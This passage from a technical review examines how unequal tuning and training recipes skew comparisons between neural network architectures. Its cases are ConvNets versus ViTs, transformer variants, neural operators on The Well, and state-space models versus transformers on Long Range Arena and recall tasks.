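These results show a real disadvantage for the available ConvNeXt models, but they're a poor test of the architecture. The teacher was a ViT, and its features may be easier for a student with the same kind of structure to copy. *DINOv3* calls the transfer to ConvNeXt non-trivial. Training also matters far more here than the difference between the families. An ordinary ConvNeXt-B, pretrained with labels, scored only 26.5 on the same segmentation test, so distillation added almost 20 points. Changing the distillation procedure can add more. The smallest DINOv3 ConvNeXt scored 42.7, and *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) reports 43.5 for a network of the same design distilled differently.

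The ranking can also reverse on specialised tasks. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) compares DINOv3 networks at finding changes between satellite images, scoring the overlap between predicted and true changed areas from 0 to 1. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.852, against 0.833 for a larger ViT and 0.830 for a ViT pretrained on satellite images. These figures come from one dataset and one surrounding system, which may suit ConvNeXt better. In 3D medical segmentation, ConvNets were already better developed than their rivals. *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024) found that many claimed improvements over ConvNets disappeared against properly configured ConvNet baselines, and that ConvNets still gave the best results.

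There is little evidence that ConvNets match ViTs in models that combine images and text. These models usually pass an image through a pretrained vision network and feed the result to a language model. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) notes that most still use a ViT. It compares vision networks with the language model and training held fixed, but this matched comparison includes no pure ConvNet. The closest is MaxViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention. The smallest MaxViT averaged 53.0 across the paper's benchmarks, compared with 52.0 and 51.4 for the two plain ViTs. Larger MaxViTs were more accurate on ImageNet but did worse in the combined model, so parity on ImageNet does not reliably predict parity in these models.

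ConvNets can also process images for language models. *ConvLLaVA* (2024) uses ConvNeXt as the only vision network and produces less than a quarter as many image tokens as a ViT would, which reduces the language model's computation. *ConvCue* (2026) keeps the existing vision network and adds a ConvNet beside it. Researchers may prefer ViTs partly for convenience as well as for accuracy. Smith and colleagues noted that a transformer can use similar components for several kinds of data, and Liu and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that attention might be the better way to connect those kinds of data.

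## Transformer variants tested under one shared recipe

Wightman and colleagues developed a separate recipe for each of two networks, but studies that cover dozens of designs usually train all of them with one recipe. Two large studies of this kind, from 2021 and 2026, tested changes to the transformer, and both concluded that most don't help. The variants share most of their parts with the standard transformer, but unequal investment still matters because researchers developed the shared recipes on the standard version.

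### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues tried to find out why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They reimplemented the changes in one codebase at Google and compared each with the same baseline, a transformer with 223 million parameters. Their main results cover 51 variants, some of which combine several changes or apply one idea to different degrees.

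Narang and colleagues trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text with the same learning-rate schedule and other settings. They then trained it further on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and trained a separate copy to translate. Wherever they could, they kept either the parameter count or the number of operations close to the baseline's. The only exception to the shared recipe was that they switched a few variants to another optimizer because these did badly with the usual one.

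The baseline finished with a loss of 1.838. Fifteen of the 51 variants finished lower, but only eight by more than 0.02. Five of those eight use gated activation functions, in which a feed-forward layer computes two sets of values and multiplies them together. The best of these five, SwiGLU, reached 1.789. The other three of the eight have roughly two to five times as many parameters as the baseline but use only some of them for each token. Most of the more extensive redesigns did worse than the baseline. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, finished at 1.863.

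Narang and colleagues noticed that most of the helpful changes were small, added parameters or running time, or came from people working in the same codebase. The last group suggests that effort mattered, since the inventors of those changes had already made them work with this code. Faulty reimplementation is a less likely explanation for the failures, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

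Narang et al. (2021) tuned only one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies a single block repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. They chose it because it has many hyperparameters and its inventors had claimed better results than the standard transformer. With the shared settings, its loss was 2.40 after an eighth of the full training, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. They tried 25 configurations. Only two improved on 2.40, and the better one reached 2.265, which was still worse than the baseline.

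This is fair evidence that the Universal Transformer is worse at this size, but the same experiment gives reason to doubt the other gaps. Twenty-five tuning trials closed about 60% of the difference in loss, while Melis and colleagues had used about 1,500 to tune one LSTM. The improvement came from cutting the repeated steps from 16 to 2 and slightly enlarging the model, so the best configuration lacked most of the repetition that defines the design.

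### The 2026 update

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with a newer set of changes. They count 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline, so they tested 19. Their baseline already includes SwiGLU and RMSNorm (a simpler kind of normalisation), both of which had done well in 2021. Changes that pass such a test can become part of the standard Transformer that later alternatives have to beat.

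Zhao and colleagues trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens and scored it by its average accuracy on twelve benchmarks. They trained the baseline three times with different random seeds. Its scores averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. They used this standard deviation to judge whether a change affected the score by more than chance would.

Testing many changes makes false positives likely. If none of the 19 had any effect, there would still be a 62% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test. Zhao and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value (the probability of so large a difference if the change did nothing) by the number of tests. Before the correction, six changes beat the baseline and six were worse. After it, five were still worse, and only two were still better:

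- Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points.
- HybridNorm, which normalises values after each feed-forward layer instead of before it, gained 0.7 points.

The evidence for these two gains is weaker than the correction suggests, because the correction treats the standard deviation as exactly known, when three runs give only a rough estimate of it. Zhao and colleagues also ran Softpick three times and did a t-test, which accounts for the small number of runs. The p-value was 0.0053, which rises to 0.10 when multiplied by 19 and is no longer significant. HybridNorm had only one run at this size.

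They then trained the baseline and twelve of the variants at 3 billion parameters, again on 23 billion tokens. The table shows the difference between each variant's average score and the baseline's, in percentage points.

| Change | What it does | 1.2B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines QK-Norm with another gated activation | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| QK-Norm | Normalises the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +1.39 |
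| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.23 | +1.18 |
| Selective Attention | Lets some attention heads mask tokens for others | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalises before and after each layer | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| ReLU² | Uses a squared activation without a gate | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| AttnRes | Mixes the outputs of all earlier layers | −6.11 | −6.67 |
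| Sigmoid attention | Computes each attention weight independently | −16.12 | −18.03 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises after each feed-forward layer | +0.67 | failed |
| SSMax | Scales attention scores with sequence length | −6.21 | failed |
| HyperConnections | Adds a second, slower path between layers | −2.03 | failed |

HybridNorm, one of the two changes that had passed the correction, failed to train at 3B. Zhao and colleagues tried three seeds, and each run broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000.

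All seven candidate improvements that finished at 3B beat the baseline, which seems to conflict with the paper's title. Zhao and colleagues had picked these seven because they beat the baseline at 1.2B, so the seven don't represent published changes in general. There was also only one baseline run at 3B, and an unlucky run would make every change look better. But if noise at 3B is similar to noise at 1.2B, that run would have to be more than four standard deviations too low to explain even the smallest gain, so at least some of these changes probably help. The seven ranked very differently at the two sizes, so neither ranking is reliable.

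### Sigmoid attention

Sigmoid attention had the largest drop in the study, scoring 16 points below the baseline on the benchmarks. Yet its loss on held-out text was 2.547 against the baseline's 2.489, a difference the paper reports as 2.4%. Its average benchmark score of 32.2% is close to what guessing would give, since most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. Zhao and colleagues conclude that researchers who change attention should test on benchmarks and not rely on loss.

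In the standard transformer, the softmax function turns attention's relevance scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues think that without this constraint the network can't concentrate on a single position. They point to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 42% to near zero. They also write that each of the other eleven benchmarks lost 3 to 8 points. These figures can't all be right, because such losses would lower the average across all twelve benchmarks by at most 11 points, not the reported 16.

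Their version of sigmoid attention also differs from the published one. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, studied the method at Apple. For a score s and a sequence of n tokens, the two formulas for a position's weight are:

- Apple: sigmoid(s − log n)
- Tencent: sigmoid(s + b) / n, where b is a learned number that starts at zero

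A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, so in Apple's formula a high enough score can bring one position's weight close to 1. In Tencent's formula, no weight can exceed 1/n, which is 1/1,024 in these training runs. The network can compensate by making other values larger, but it still gets a much weaker signal from one position than from many. That may be why Tencent's version did so badly on LAMBADA.

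Ramapuram and colleagues had warned that dividing by n is not enough, and that the network also needs LayerScale, a learned factor that scales each layer's output, and a suitable starting value for b. The 16-point loss at Tencent is therefore not a test of Apple's method. With Apple's own recipe, which at larger sizes includes an extra normalisation layer, sigmoid attention matched softmax. At 7 billion parameters, sigmoid averaged 59.6% and softmax 59.0%, while on LAMBADA they scored 66.5% and 67.2%.

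The mismatch between loss and benchmark scores may have a simpler cause. SSMax, whose formula also contains n, shows the same pattern, scoring 6 points lower with a loss only 3% higher. The training and validation texts were all 1,024 tokens long, while many benchmark questions are much shorter. If the code set n to the input length, both networks used a scaling on those questions that they had not been trained with, which could sharply lower their benchmark scores without affecting validation loss. This is a guess, but rerunning the benchmarks with n fixed at 1,024 would test it.

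### Equal settings and equal effort

A shared recipe equalises settings but not research effort. Write L(A, r) for the loss of an architecture A trained with recipe r, and let T be the standard transformer and r_T the recipe that people developed for it. A shared-recipe test measures

L(A, r_T) − L(T, r_T).

A comparison under equal effort would train each architecture with its own best recipe. Training both with r_T instead understates A's performance and may also understate T's. If r_T is nearly ideal for the standard transformer, the error for T is close to zero, and the test can only make A look worse than it is.

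Changing a single setting can reverse a ranking. *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares its design and a standard transformer with 550 million parameters under three initialisation schemes, which set a network's starting values. The table gives perplexity on web text for two of these schemes.

| Initialisation | Standard transformer | HybridNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.29 | 20.44 |
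| Megatron | 20.44 | 20.00 |

The standard transformer beats HybridNorm with normal initialisation but loses to it with Megatron initialisation. When each uses its best scheme, HybridNorm leads by 0.29. These differences are small and may partly be noise, but published gains from such changes are often no larger.

Zhao and colleagues suspect the same problem with LayerScale, which lost 0.9 points in their test. LayerScale starts every layer's contribution near zero, and they suggest it learns too slowly under an optimizer recipe tuned for ordinary layers. Its inventors had tuned the starting value and the other hyperparameters together.

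The second error may have affected the results at 3B. Zhao and colleagues kept the learning rate from the 1.2B models, although larger models often need a lower one. Ramapuram and colleagues found that QK-Norm makes language models much less sensitive to the learning rate. The three variants with QK-Norm took the first three places at 3B, and part of their advantage could come from tolerating a learning rate that was wrong for the baseline.

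A shared codebase can also handicap a variant. Zhao and colleagues at Tencent left out half of HyperConnections because their code didn't give the module access to a layer's input. Their HybridNorm omits the extra normalisation inside attention that Zhuo and colleagues credit with making training stable. With that normalisation, Zhuo and colleagues trained a 29-layer network without trouble, though it had only 543 million parameters. Tencent's 3B models had one layer fewer. HybridNorm's failure at 3B is therefore good evidence against Tencent's version but weak evidence against the original.

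### The case for a fixed recipe

Both groups knew about this problem and defended their use of shared settings. Zhao and colleagues argue that tuning each method would bring back the confound they wanted to remove, since a method could then win because it had received more tuning. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful improvement should work without special settings, and that if settings were the main problem, at least a few of their variants should have done well with the shared ones by luck.

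The argument from luck is weak. A recipe developed on the standard transformer suits variants whose best settings are close to its own, and most of these make only small changes. Narang and colleagues found gains mostly among small changes. This could be because the recipe held back the larger ones or because larger changes are usually bad, and their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

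Requiring an improvement to work without special settings makes sense for someone deciding what to adopt, because retuning a large model is expensive. But this criterion favours the established architecture, whose own special settings have become the defaults.

Tuning each method brings back the confound only if some methods get more tuning than others. An equal search for every method avoids this, as in the 2017 comparison of recurrent cells. *Learn, Freeze, and Transfer an Activation Function Across Architectures* (2026) compares eleven activation functions, each given the same search over learning rate and weight decay. The search changed the rankings, but the paper's own activation function still came first in 11 of 16 combinations of network and dataset.

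The main obstacle to tuning every model separately is the compute required. One of Zhao and colleagues' 1.2B runs took eight accelerators about 16 hours. Even 25 trials for each of their 20 models would take 64,000 accelerator-hours, compared with 2,560 for a single run of each. Tuning small models and transferring the settings to large ones takes much less compute. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) reports 100 hyperparameter searches each for a standard transformer and a new variant, using small models on consumer graphics cards. The paper calls the problem the "Parameterization Lottery", in which a new architecture's success depends on whether it happens to suit existing hyperparameters. However, a search over existing settings can't supply a missing idea, such as the log n term that someone had to work out for sigmoid attention.

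Zhao and colleagues concede that retuning might stabilize the three methods that failed at 3B, and that the shared recipe disadvantages methods whose inventors recommend different settings. They limit their claim to this recipe and to models with 1.2 to 3 billion parameters.

With that limit, the practical conclusion of both studies holds up well. A team with a working transformer pipeline and no budget for retuning should expect little from most published changes. The larger gains are also credible evidence about design, because those changes succeeded with settings that weren't chosen for them. The failures are much weaker evidence, especially where the tested version differs from the published one. Neither study's results can be extended to architectures that differ more from the transformer, such as recurrent models, whose performance can depend heavily on the learning rate.

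### A shared recipe that suited nobody

In both of these studies, the shared recipe at least worked well for the baseline. The Well, a benchmark built from 15 terabytes of physics simulations, including fluids, sound waves and exploding stars, did little or no tuning for any of its models. It reported scores for four networks, two convolutional and two neural operators. A neural operator learns to map one whole physical field, such as the pressure at every point, to another, such as the pressure a moment later. The Well limited each run to 12 hours and presented the scores as examples, but later papers used them as baselines to beat.

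Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, re-tuned one of the four, the Tucker-factorized Fourier Neural Operator (TFNO), which breaks a field into waves of different frequencies and learns how to transform the lowest ones. They varied seven hyperparameters, tried tens of configurations for each dataset, and kept the 12-hour limit. Their networks were given only the current state of a simulation, whereas the published ones were given up to four earlier states.

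The re-tuned TFNO beat both published neural operators on 15 of 17 tasks. Its error was lower than the published TFNO's by a factor of 4.6 on the median task, with gains ranging from nothing on a few tasks to more than 75-fold on one. The 75-fold gain owes more to the poor published score than to the tuning, because all four published networks had errors above 10 on that task, while a model that always predicts the average would score 1.0. In a more typical large gain, the error on a task about sound waves in a maze fell from 0.506 to 0.023, a factor of 22.

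Pincha and colleagues ran each selected configuration only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. One member of the group, Anima Anandkumar, co-invented the Fourier neural operator, so they probably knew which settings to try. Neither point casts much doubt on the main result, because random variation is unlikely to explain a 22-fold difference and the group used the same software library as the published baselines.

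The re-tuned TFNO also beat the best of the four published networks on 10 of the 17 tasks. Pincha and colleagues still decline to rank the architectures, because the convolutional networks had received almost no tuning and might improve just as much if tuned. They ask that future comparisons put comparable effort into tuning each kind of model.

Their results also show that equal running time doesn't guarantee this. Seven of the 17 runs were still improving when the 12 hours ran out. On the maze task, they repeated the search with a 36-hour limit, and it selected a larger network with a lower learning rate. The error fell by another factor of 4.7, to about 1/104 of the published value. The 12-hour limit had favoured small networks that learn quickly, so an architecture that needs longer training could lose such a comparison even with the same number of trials.

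## State-space models and transformers under different training choices

State-space models are among the transformer's main competitors on long sequences. Unequal training has made transformers look far worse than they are on one widely used benchmark, and has made state-space models look incapable of recall tasks that they can learn.

In a state-space layer, the fixed-size summary of the sequence is called the state, x. At each step n, the layer updates it from the input u and produces an output y:

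x_n = A x_{n−1} + B u_n

y_n = C x_n

An input from k steps back affects the output through C Aᵏ B, so A determines how quickly the layer forgets. If A multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step, less than 0.003% of an input's effect is left after 100 steps. S4, an influential early state-space model, starts training with values of A derived from theory so that memory fades slowly. Mamba, a later design, computes these quantities from each input, so the layer can keep some tokens for a long time and drop others immediately.

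### The Long Range Arena re-test

Long Range Arena is a set of six classification tasks with sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The inputs include film reviews split into characters, images flattened into rows of pixels, and drawings in which the model must trace a path. The transformer averaged 53.7% and did no better than guessing on the longest task. S4 later averaged 86.1%. Many papers cited the transformer's poor score as a reason to develop new architectures.

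In these comparisons, researchers trained both the state-space models and the transformers from random starting values on the labelled examples alone, although people normally pretrain transformers before using them. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) added a pretraining stage, which they call self-pretraining, that used only the task's own training sequences. They trained each model either to fill in hidden parts of a sequence (half of an image, 15% of a text) or to predict each next token, and then trained the same model on the labels.

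The table gives average accuracy on the six tasks.

| Model | From scratch | After self-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | 53.7% | 81.3% (hidden tokens), 81.8% (next token) |
| Transformer, mostly larger, rotary position encoding | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

The gap fell from 32.4 points to 0.5, but self-pretraining wasn't the only cause. Enlarging the transformer and changing its position encoding cut the gap to 11.8 points without self-pretraining. Self-pretraining the transformer at its original size cut the gap to about 5 points. These effects overlap, so the share of the improvement credited to each depends on which is counted first.

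Self-pretraining takes extra compute, so Amos and colleagues checked whether longer ordinary training would have done as well. On two tasks, they fixed the total number of passes through the data and split them between self-pretraining and ordinary training. The transformer's accuracy still rose from 75.0% to between 84% and 85% on images, and from 79.1% to over 90% on film reviews. S4 hardly changed on images and gained one to two points on reviews. At equal training length, the transformer finished about a point ahead of S4 on reviews and about 3 points behind on images.

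S4 gained little from self-pretraining because its starting values already provide much of what a model learns that way. Amos and colleagues tested this on four of the tasks with a much simpler state-space model. The simple model averaged 55.0% with random starting values and no pretraining, against 82.9% for S4. Self-pretraining raised it to 80.5%. S4's initialisation drew on years of theoretical work by its designers, while the transformer had received nothing comparable for these tasks, so the unequal effort favoured S4 in this comparison.

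Part of S4's advantage remained in the re-test, however. On the image task, S4 led at every model size from 100,000 to 10 million parameters, even after both models were pretrained on the task. On Speech Commands, a test of recognising spoken words from raw audio, self-pretraining left the gap between the one-directional models at 9 points, but cut it from 9 to 5 points for models that could use the whole recording. The transformer's attention covered only blocks of 4,000 samples and their neighbours, because full attention over 16,000 required too much computation, which may explain some of the remaining gap. On a path-tracing task with 65,536 pixels, S4 reached 87.1%, while the transformer required too much computation to train.

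Long Range Arena was also a poor guide to language modelling. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) lists averages of 66.4% for Mamba and 84.0% for S4 on five of the benchmark's tasks, although language-model developers have built on Mamba. These scores, taken from an earlier paper, are for models trained without self-pretraining, so Mamba might do better with a different training recipe. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) concludes that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between good models and notes that later papers stopped using it.

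### Recall and the learning rate

A language model often has to repeat something from earlier in the text, such as a name or a number. Multi-query associative recall tests this with random tokens. The model reads a list of key-value pairs and then has to give the value for each of several keys. After "A 6 I 9 C 7", for example, the key C should produce 7. The pairs change in every sequence, so the model can't memorise them during training.

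Earlier researchers had concluded that recurrent models solve associative recall only if their width (the number of values they use to represent each token) is about as large as the sequence is long. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, suspected that the learning rate explained this result. They reran the original code with the few learning rates it used, then searched a finer grid. The study took more than 3,000 training runs and about 20,000 GPU-hours.

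A two-layer transformer solved the task over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena, a related design based on long convolutions, scored near zero at most rates and nearly perfectly at a few, which the original grid could miss. Okpekpe and Orvieto plot these narrow ranges but don't report them as numbers. Missing them has a large effect on the conclusion. With a suitable learning rate, a single-layer Mamba of width 64 solved sequences of 256 tokens with 16 pairs, a task that should need a width of about 256 under the earlier rule.

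A little arithmetic shows how a coarse grid produces this kind of error. Suppose a model learns only at rates within a range whose top is w times its bottom, and the grid tests rates that are s times apart. If nobody knows where the range lies, the chance that some tested rate falls inside it is

log w / log s, or 1 if w is larger than s.

A grid of learning rates spaced ten times apart always includes a rate that works if the working range spans a factor of 100, but only 30% of the time if the range spans a factor of 2. In the other 70% of cases, the model scores near zero at every tested rate and looks incapable of the task. Repeating the runs with new random seeds doesn't help, because every run uses the same rates. The best rate can also change with the model's width, so a grid might include a working rate at some widths but not at others. The failures would then make it look as if the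 task required a minimum width.

Okpekpe and Orvieto found the same sensitivity on a copying task, in which the model has to reproduce a whole string of tokens. Matching parameter counts also proved ambiguous there:

| Network | Layers | Width | Parameters | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150M | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80M | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150M | 16% |
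| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150M | 100% |

A researcher who scaled Mamba to 150 million parameters by adding layers would conclude that it can't copy, while one who widened it instead would find no gap between it and the transformer. Widening did not help a single-layer transformer, which recalled only 2% of the pairs at any width, while a single-layer Mamba recalled 99%. Adding a short convolution to the transformer's keys or values raised its score to 99%.

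Some recurrent designs performed poorly even after tuning. In one set of single-layer tests, Hyena and two other recurrent designs, H3 and RWKV, recalled between 19% and 30% of the pairs, compared with 99% for Mamba. Okpekpe and Orvieto's thesis that recurrent models and transformers differ mainly in how well they train, not in what they can express, therefore fits Mamba better than recurrent models in general. They also tested only synthetic tasks, and they say the next step is to check the result on language.

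### Carrying a learning rate from small models to large ones

Reusing a small model's learning rate on a large one would avoid most of the computation needed for a fine search, but it fails with ordinary initialisation because the best rate usually falls as the network gets wider. Maximal update parameterization (µP) is a set of scaling rules meant to correct for this. It adjusts the starting weights to the network's width and divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the width, so that each update changes the weights by about the same proportion at any width.

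Researchers developed µP for standard networks and validated it on transformers, but theory predicted that it would have problems with state-space layers. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested µP on hybrids, which combine attention and state-space layers and which several commercial developers now use. The table shows the best learning rate found for four of the paper's seven designs. The µP values are base rates, which µP then scales down, so their sizes can't be compared with the other values.

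| Network | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 | µP, all three widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 1.0 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| Alternating Mamba and transformer blocks | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| Mamba and attention side by side in every block | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1.0 |

With µP, the same learning rate was best at every width for all seven designs. The tested rates were spaced about a factor of three apart, so the search could have missed smaller shifts. With ordinary initialisation, the lowest rate tested for Mamba and the alternating hybrid was 0.003, so their best rates at the larger widths may be lower than the table shows.

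Reusing a small model's learning rate with ordinary initialisation penalises some architectures more than others. Seo and colleagues found that it raised the loss on a set of educational web pages by 1.1% to 8.7%, depending on the design. With the earlier example's scaling exponent of −0.05, offsetting those increases would take 1.2 to 5.3 times the training compute. Two equally good designs could therefore appear to differ several-fold in efficiency even if the same search was used for both.

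A training recipe designed for state-space models can also work worse than one borrowed from transformers. Other researchers had derived a version of µP for state-space models that assumes infinitely wide networks whose state grows with width, but in practice Mamba's state size per channel stays fixed. When Seo and colleagues applied this version to Mamba and the hybrids, the best learning rate drifted again, and the loss on Wikipedia text was 5% to 8% higher than with the original µP rules.

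The original rules also worked on a version of Nemotron-H, a commercial hybrid that Nvidia designed independently. Its loss stayed within about 3% of the best over a fivefold range of learning rates, so it was much less sensitive to learning rate than Mamba was on the recall task. Yet a 3% difference in loss would correspond to 1.8 times the compute under the same exponent. Most of the sweeps used short sequences and a single random seed, and the largest model had 1.24 billion parameters. Seo and colleagues also chose rates by training loss, so their results don't show whether the same rate is best for learning to recall.

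### What a fixed-size state cannot store

Better training can't remove the limit on how much a fixed-size state can hold. If the state has b bits, it can take at most 2ᵇ different values. A random string of n tokens from a vocabulary of V can take Vⁿ values, and to copy any such string exactly, the model needs a different state for each one. So

b ≥ n log₂ V.

With the recall task's vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, each token takes 13 bits. Storing a random string of 1,000 tokens therefore takes at least 13,000 bits, and a string twice as long takes twice as many. A transformer avoids a fixed memory limit by storing values for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text.

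Okpekpe and Orvieto's successful runs were far below the limit of what Mamba's state can store. A Mamba layer of width 64 typically has a state of about 2,000 numbers (64 × 2 × 16). Sixteen pairs contain 32 tokens, or 416 bits, so the layer had to store only about a fifth of a bit per number. Mamba's success at this length is good evidence that the earlier failures came from poor training, but little evidence about its recall over much longer texts.

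*A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) compares the two architectures on a task where a model reads a stream of inputs and responses, linked by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and predicts each next response. The model's regret is its total squared error over T steps minus that of the ideal Bayesian predictor. Regret grows in proportion to √T for a good predictor, so its average excess error per step goes to zero, and in proportion to T for a bad one.

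The recall result concerns a version in which each response depends on the most recent earlier input with a particular key, out of R possible keys. Standard softmax attention achieves √T growth with a width proportional to log R. A state-space model needs a total state size of at least about R / log R, and Arda and colleagues construct one that succeeds with a size proportional to R. Ignoring constant factors, 1,024 keys require a width of about 10 for attention and a state of at least 100 numbers for the state-space model. The transformer's advantage depends on the softmax, because attention without it fails at any width if the number of layers is fixed.

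These theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The inputs and the noise are Gaussian, and the keys arrive in shuffled cycles.
- The keys are short vectors that are all clearly different from one another.
- Only the first state-space layer has updates that depend on the input, unlike Mamba, in which every layer does.
- The theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and they don't show that training would find it.

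Unlike the argument from bits, the proof allows unlimited numerical precision, so the limit comes from the form of the state update. Attention's advantage applies only to width. It has to keep a window of past tokens that grows with √T, so its total memory isn't exponentially smaller.

Arda and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers and Mamba-2 models on a related task with 8 to 128 keys. The smallest width at which a transformer did well stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed rose steeply with the number of keys. They took the best run for each setting from a fixed sweep over learning rates and seeds. This makes bad luck a less likely explanation, although a fixed sweep had also missed the narrow range of learning rates that worked for Mamba in the earlier recall tests. The agreement with the theory is a better reason to think the gap comes from the architecture.

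The same theory favours state-space models on tasks where every response depends on the input from a fixed number of steps earlier, if that number is small compared with √T. On these tasks, a state-space model achieves the same growth in regret as a transformer with less memory. In experiments on one such task, the smallest successful transformer used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest successful Mamba-2. State-space models therefore have weaker recall but need less memory on some tasks, and the weaker recall matters most for uses that depend on exact retrieval from long inputs.

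### Whether the narrow window is a cost of the architecture

The need for a precise learning rate could be a flaw in Mamba or a sign that people haven't yet worked out how to train it. One plausible structural cause is that Mamba's state decays at every step, and the decay compounds over a sequence. With a decay factor of 0.99, about 0.7% of a signal is left after 500 steps, but with 0.98 only 0.004% is. A small change to one parameter can therefore change the model's long-range memory more than a hundredfold, and the training signal passing back through the same steps shrinks in the same way. Attention doesn't have this compounding decay, because each token connects directly to every earlier one.

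Okpekpe and Orvieto's results with DeltaNet suggest that not all fixed-size states have this problem. DeltaNet is a recurrent design that corrects what the state holds for a particular key and has no general decay. At widths up to 256, it tolerated about as wide a range of learning rates as the transformer. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that the lack of decay is the reason but haven't proved it. Mamba-2, whose state still decays, was only slightly more tolerant than Mamba.

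Initialisation and scaling rules also matter. Seo and colleagues found that, with ordinary initialisation, widening their networks from 128 to 2,048 lowered the highest stable learning rate from between 0.3 and 1.0 to between 0.03 and 0.1. With µP, the networks remained stable at every rate in that sweep. Arda and colleagues tested how models average past evidence. Mamba-2's regret was 1.9 times the transformer's when equal weighting was best, but the transformer's was 4.3 times Mamba-2's when recent evidence deserved more weight. Starting each model from weights that favoured the other kind of averaging largely closed both gaps without changing the architectures.

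Mamba's narrow range of workable learning rates is therefore a real disadvantage for someone training it today, but research of the kind transformers have already received could probably remove much of it. It should therefore add little to a compute penalty measured after equal research effort. The disadvantage is also smaller than it first appears. A compute penalty compares only final training runs, and the search for a learning rate takes additional compute, but that search can be run on a smaller model. Seo and colleagues transferred a learning rate from a hybrid with 58 million parameters to one with 624 million. At equal numbers of training tokens, twenty trials on the small model would use about as much compute as two runs of the large one. To ease the recall limit, however, a designer has to enlarge the state or add attention, because tuning the learning rate does not give the state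 more room.

### Comparisons at billions of parameters

Recent large comparisons mostly involve hybrids, which use a few attention layers for exact recall and layers that need less compute for the rest. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) explains that attention retrieves particular items accurately, while the recurrent layers track a situation as it changes. Its proofs, like those for other hybrids, show that the combination can do things that neither kind of layer can do efficiently alone. A hybrid's success is therefore not evidence that a pure state-space model would match a transformer.

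*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares two open models with 7 billion parameters. One is Olmo 3, an existing transformer, and the other is a hybrid in which a form of DeltaNet replaces most of the attention layers. The hybrid needed significantly fewer training tokens to reach the same loss on web text and the same accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU, and it was ahead on both by the end of a run on 6 trillion tokens. After a further stage of training, it led in every area tested. It also did better on the longest inputs in RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, with either of two methods for extending the context. This suggests that attention in a minority of layers can be enough for retrieval.

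The published scores are strong evidence that a hybrid can match a good transformer at a practical scale, but they don't measure the hybrid's advantage at equal effort. Nobody can afford to tune each design separately with runs of 6 trillion tokens. A team that builds a hybrid from a finished transformer inherits its data and recipe, and can then adjust them for the new layers. If the transformer had no second round of adjustment, some of the hybrid's lead could come from that extra tuning. But a recipe inherited from a transformer might also hold the hybrid back, and the published scores are consistent with either explanation.

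Other hybrids have also been tuned extensively. Seo and colleagues report that the developers of Falcon-H1, a family of hybrids with up to 34 billion parameters, jointly tuned 35 multipliers that control learning rates, weight decay and the scale of internal values in separate components. Comparing such a model with a transformer trained at default settings would overstate the hybrid's advantage.

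The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* cites a pure state-space model, a Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, that beat a strong transformer recipe under the same training conditions. It cautions that this is one result at one scale and doesn't show that state-space models are better in general. In 2024, other researchers compared models with 8 billion parameters and found that a hybrid based on Mamba-2 beat a pure transformer across benchmarks. Okpekpe and Orvieto cite the same study as evidence that pure state-space models are weak at tasks that need copying or learning from examples in the prompt, even though their perplexity can be similar to that of transformers.

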